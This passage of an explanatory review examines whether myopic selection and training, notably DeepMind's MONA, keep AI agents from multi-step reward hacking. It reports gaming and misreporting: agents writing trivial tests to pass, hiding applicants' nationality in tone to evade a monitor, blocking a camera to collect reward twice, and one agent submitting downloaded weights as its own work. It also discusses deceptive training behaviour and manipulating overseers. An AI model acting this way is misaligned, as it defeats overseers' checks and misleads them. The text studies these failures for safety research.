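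Good selection can have the opposite effect by keeping mistakes out of the record. Bhandari and colleagues found that, among failed K2-Horizon runs, a third of unassisted runs repeated a failed command, compared with 10% of those with selection at each turn.

Reward hacking can fall during repeated selection on a score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents whose code was rewritten and selected by grade. On 38 test cases outside the selection benchmark, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for two later ones. The signal used to select agents was separate from the one each agent optimized, which may have helped, but the experiment does not identify which changes caused the decline.

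## Does short-sighted selection limit a long-running agent?

Choosing every step by a score that ignores its effects on later steps is one way to keep an agent from exploiting those effects. This short-sighted selection might limit how far ahead the agent plans, how much optimization builds up over a run, or how much harm the agent does. An agent that cannot plan ahead may still be heavily optimized and harmful, so these are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. The best evidence concerns planning and comes from training experiments rather than decoding.

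### What a forward-looking score adds

Suppose a coding agent writes a set of tests and then a program, which is checked only against those tests. The base model's programs are correct 30% of the time. Of the test sets it writes, 10% are easy and the rest are thorough. Only correct programs pass thorough tests, but 90% of all its programs pass easy ones. At both steps, a decoder draws four candidates and keeps the best, breaking ties at random. It always scores programs by whether they pass the tests, and the table compares three ways of scoring the tests themselves.

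| Score for the tests | Easy tests chosen | Program passes | Program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No selection at either step* | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Are the tests valid? | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Will the program pass? | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Does an overseer find them thorough? | 0.0001 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Easy tests are as valid as thorough ones, so scoring for validity leaves the probability of choosing them at 0.10. A scorer that predicts the final result rates easy tests higher because they make passing more likely. The decoder then picks easy tests whenever they appear among the four candidates, which raises the pass rate and lowers the share of correct programs.

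The argument for short-sighted selection is that it cannot build a scheme whose benefit comes only after several steps. If each score covers only the present step, selection doesn't favour the scheme's opening moves. But a step score can still reflect the future, as the last row shows. An overseer who knows what tests are for can prefer thorough ones before any program exists.

### Plans the base model already contains

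A scheme can still occur when selection leaves its probability unchanged. Human writing contains many long plans, and a base model trained on it may continue one without help from selection once the first step is in the record.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step 1% of proposals begin a harmful plan that the base model would then complete. Without selection, the plan starts in 18% of runs. If its opening move is also the best way to do the current subtask, best-of-4 at each step raises this to 55%, even though the scores don't include the plan's later payoff. If the opening move is always the worst candidate, the plan starts only when all four proposals begin it, which happens in about one in five million runs. Short-sighted selection therefore suppresses plans that require a sacrifice now, but it can make a plan more likely if each of its steps looks good on its own.

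Selection that works one step at a time can also take the long run into account. Many process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in success, so each choice depends on the expected final outcome. With an exact value function, step-by-step sampling reproduces the whole-response tilt, which also makes any scheme that earns a high final reward more likely.

### MONA: training one step at a time

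Researchers at Google DeepMind tested short-sighted training directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of them enough alone. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximize

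r_t + E[γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + …],

where γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces everything after r_t with a single term:

r_t + A_t.

A_t is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. It plays the same role as U in the soft Bellman equation, but it comes from the overseer's foresight, not from the agent's later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

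The experiments gave ordinary training and MONA exactly the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage, and the program earned reward for the tests it passed. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA agents had lower measured reward, but their programs did better on the separate tests. This matches the pattern in the made-up example above, and it appeared across ten training runs of each method.

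The second environment used synthetic loan applications. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than the identical finances of an English applicant. Swapping the nationality labels sharply reduced this agent's performance, but not that of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

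The starting model also affects what the agent learns. In one experiment in this environment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The agent with ordinary training still avoided mentioning it and encoded it in the tone. They think the starting model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it explored. Some of the good behaviour under MONA may likewise come from the starting model's habits, since the approval signal in both language-model environments covered very little.

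Both environments have only two steps, and the researchers built them to make hacking possible. The results show that removing later rewards can prevent a particular kind of scheme, but not how often such schemes arise in ordinary work.

### A dial for the horizon

The third environment allows longer runs. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera with one and collect the reward twice.

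Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon, the window of M steps over which the agent counts rewards. The overseer's approval covers what comes after. MONA has the shortest window, and ordinary training has one as long as the episode. A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, while this window leaves them out of the count entirely. But if the window is longer than one step, rewards just outside it still have an indirect influence, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards inside it.

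With accurate approval, the fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box as intended. As the window grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent with a short window could fail the task, and it needed a longer window to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some window lengths.

Finding such a window would be harder in practice. The researchers took their approval signal from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, and they knew what hacking looked like. A developer who cannot recognize hacking cannot directly tell when the window is too long.

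### What carries over to decoding

MONA changes how a developer trains a model, whereas a decoder selects among the outputs of a fixed model. MONA's argument about incentives partly applies to decoders too. If a decoder ranks proposed actions by an overseer's judgement, without running them to see what follows, a set-up step gets no extra probability from a payoff the overseer does not foresee. Best-of-n can also raise an action's probability by at most a factor of n at any one step, while training can make an action common even if the base model almost never takes it. But a decoder does not remove plans the model already has, and MONA does not guarantee that a model has none. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with an ingrained "character" might hack rewards even though the training gave it no incentive to.

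The source of the score matters more than the number of steps selected at once. In another test on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent still optimized only one step, but hacking returned: it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. A value function for decoding works in almost the same way, by averaging the results of base-model continuations. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several methods of generating step scores automatically, including the one behind Math-Shepherd, the process reward model in Dalal and colleagues' experiments.

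They rank possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether the action will help the agent, without observing what the agent does next. Most of the experiments used this kind of approval.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without reporting the problem.
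4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and the result determines the approval. The agent then gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

In Bhandari and colleagues' terminal tasks, stronger models chose among proposed actions. These models fit the second or third kind, because they judged each action before anyone knew how the run would end. The study measured pass rates, so it gives little evidence about whether such judges prevent multi-step schemes.

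### The older debate about myopia

Alignment researchers had argued about short-sighted training for years before MONA, under the name "myopia". Richard Ngo questioned its value in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Farquhar and colleagues cite his essay for the risk that a model trained to optimize only one step ahead learns to optimize over longer spans at run time. They accept that short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour, as when next-token prediction yields models that write coherent paragraphs.

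*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post coauthored by Evan Hubinger, makes the same distinction between short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning. In its central example, an agent can press a button to gain 1 point now but lose 10 points in the next episode. The hope is that a short-sighted agent will always press. An agent that holds back gives up reward now for more later, much as a deceptive model might behave well in training to gain freedom afterwards.

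The post gives several reasons why short-sighted selection might not limit a long-running agent. The agent may reason that earlier copies of itself think exactly as it does. If all of them press, each episode after the first ends with −9 points, and if none do, each ends with zero, so holding back looks better even to an agent that cares only about the present episode. The agent may also be unsure when it is acting. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains. Or the agent may have a short-sighted goal that is harmful, such as never pressing the button.

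A commenter on the post replies that standard policy-gradient training works against some of this, because it rewards agents for defecting against their copies if the training environments include such situations. The commenter makes an exception for selection among whole policies, citing *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* by Krueger and colleagues. In the button example, pressing earns more within each episode, but if a developer runs several agents for many episodes and keeps the one with the highest average, the agent that never presses wins with an average of 0 against −9. Selection over whole runs can therefore favour long-term behaviour even when every update inside a run is short-sighted.

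Later that year, Hubinger argued more hopefully in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) that a workable notion of myopia is achievable. A common objection is that an objective powerful enough to get difficult work done may have to look ahead, so only toy objectives would be myopic.

Another dispute concerns who predicts an action's consequences. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving any reward. In short-sighted training, an overseer has to judge the email at once, which is harder. The job is easier if the overseer waits for the reply and then approves every step that led to it, but this also approves any steps the agent took to manipulate the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor can't judge the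 novel's effects without reading it, but may be persuaded by it in the process.

Defenders answer that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes. A reward for collecting berries reinforces any method that yields berries, while an overseer can disapprove of seizing the neighbour's land to get them. Critics reply that an overseer who approves actions according to how many berries they will bring recreates the same incentive. MONA's experiments support both sides, since judging actions in advance prevented hacking but basing the judgements on simulated outcomes brought it back. The experiments do not settle whether an overseer can judge steps well enough when the agent is more capable.

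### What short horizons cost

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward almost by definition. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring is enough. However, they advise against training on a monitor's score over the full horizon unless hidden reasoning is acceptable.

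Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027), in *The Time Value of Evolution*, measured how much short-sighted selection lowers performance in a different setting. A language model repeatedly modified trading programs, and a controller chose whether each change should be small, medium or large. One version of the controller got credit for the best program found later in an eight-step line of descent, and the other got credit only for the immediate change in performance. Both versions had the same model, data and computing budget in 90 paired runs.

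The measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's return by its volatility. On later market data that the search had not used, the average was 1.32 with long-term credit and 0.86 with immediate credit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.11 to 0.80, and the long-term version did better in about 63% of the pairs. Many useful changes first made a program worse. With long-term credit, 48% of these temporary losses led to a new best program, compared with 40% with immediate credit.

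Most of the benefit came from looking a few steps ahead. In a smaller comparison on one market, extending the credit from one step to four raised the best validation score, averaged over the search, by 0.40. Extending it from four to eight added 0.20, but the interval for that gain includes zero. A more conservative test of all the methods on that market showed no significant difference on the later data (p = 0.265), though it used only a third of the runs. The immediate-credit controller also learned from trees of changes explored five levels deep, so it was not completely short-sighted, and the comparison may understate how much short-sighted selection hurts performance.

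Like a shorter scoring horizon, a shorter run limits what an agent can build up, but the two restrictions are different. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks in speeding up or improving AI software. For each task, they compared one long run with the best of two half-length runs and the best of four quarter-length runs, at equal GPU-hours. The long run lasted 12 hours for tasks on single operations and 24 hours for the others.

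| Type of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 102.6% |
| Components | 96.9% |
| Complete systems | 77.3% |

The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Claude did better with short runs on both single-operation tasks and on one training component. In four comparisons, the short runs were ahead when their time ran out, and the long run overtook them later. On one component task, it did so after 13.9 hours for Astra and 12.7 for Claude.

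The likely reason is that work on a complete system builds on earlier work, while a single operation may benefit more from a fresh start. But each long-run score comes from one run, so chance could explain some of the difference between the two models. The comparison is also weak evidence about short-sighted scoring, because every agent could see its earlier test results and plan around them, even in the short runs.

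Longer runs can also make training noisier. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that receive one reward at the end of a run. Standard policy-gradient training multiplies that reward by a sum of terms, one for each turn. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much effect on the result, the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of turns. An estimate from a 100-turn run then has about 20 times the variance of one from a five-turn run. A good score for each step avoids this problem, so short-sighted training may be faster even if its best possible result is worse.

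Their own remedy keeps the long horizon. It makes random changes to the model's parameters, runs each changed model to the end of the task, and moves the parameters towards the changes that did well. On Sudoku puzzles that took at least 5 or 10 turns, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. At 15 turns, it beat the best reinforcement learning result by 12.5%. There were only 32 test puzzles, so a lead of 12.5 percentage points would be four puzzles.

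Longer runs are also more likely to contain mistakes. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, 95% of five-turn runs would avoid one, but only 37% of 100-turn runs would. Real errors are not independent, since a mistake that stays in the record can cause others. Short-sighted selection can remove immediately visible errors, such as a command that will fail, but it is less effective at removing an early choice that looks reasonable and turns out badly 50 turns later.

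### Total optimization and harm

None of this evidence shows that short-sighted selection limits total optimization. MONA maximizes the score at each step and doesn't require the choice to be mild. In the earlier example with 100 independent steps, best-of-4 at each step raised the total reward by 10.3 standard deviations without looking ahead. A short horizon can reduce the distance from the base model in particular cases. In the two-token A/B example, always taking the higher immediate reward moves the decoder 0.69 nats from the base model, while always reaching the best ending moves it 1.39 nats. But this reduction depends on the rewards, so a developer who wants to limit optimization over the whole run has to impose that limit separately.

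The evidence on harm is narrower than the evidence on planning. MONA prevented three harms that depended on a set-up step, but it does not address harm within one step. In the programming environment, for example, an agent could ignore the problem and write a program that returns the expected answer for each test. Steps can also combine to cause harm without any planning, as when the quantilizer in the share-trading example crashed the market.

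Good or bad behavior by agents trained on long-run outcomes does not test these claims. Zheng and colleagues' agents learned from the final result of each run, so nothing in their training was short-sighted. Infrathon likewise gave its agents hours to improve a final score. On a task to reduce the memory that AI models use while generating video, Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded the weights of a human-designed solution and submitted them as its own. A separate model that checked submissions rejected the entry. This shows that checking an individual action can catch a violation in a long run, but it doesn't show whether short-sighted selection would have made the violation less likely.

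Farquhar and colleagues advise that, for MONA to limit harm, each step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. A weak agent could take long steps, but even a short step might be too long to be safe if the agent is very capable. They describe the size of this constraint as uncertain.
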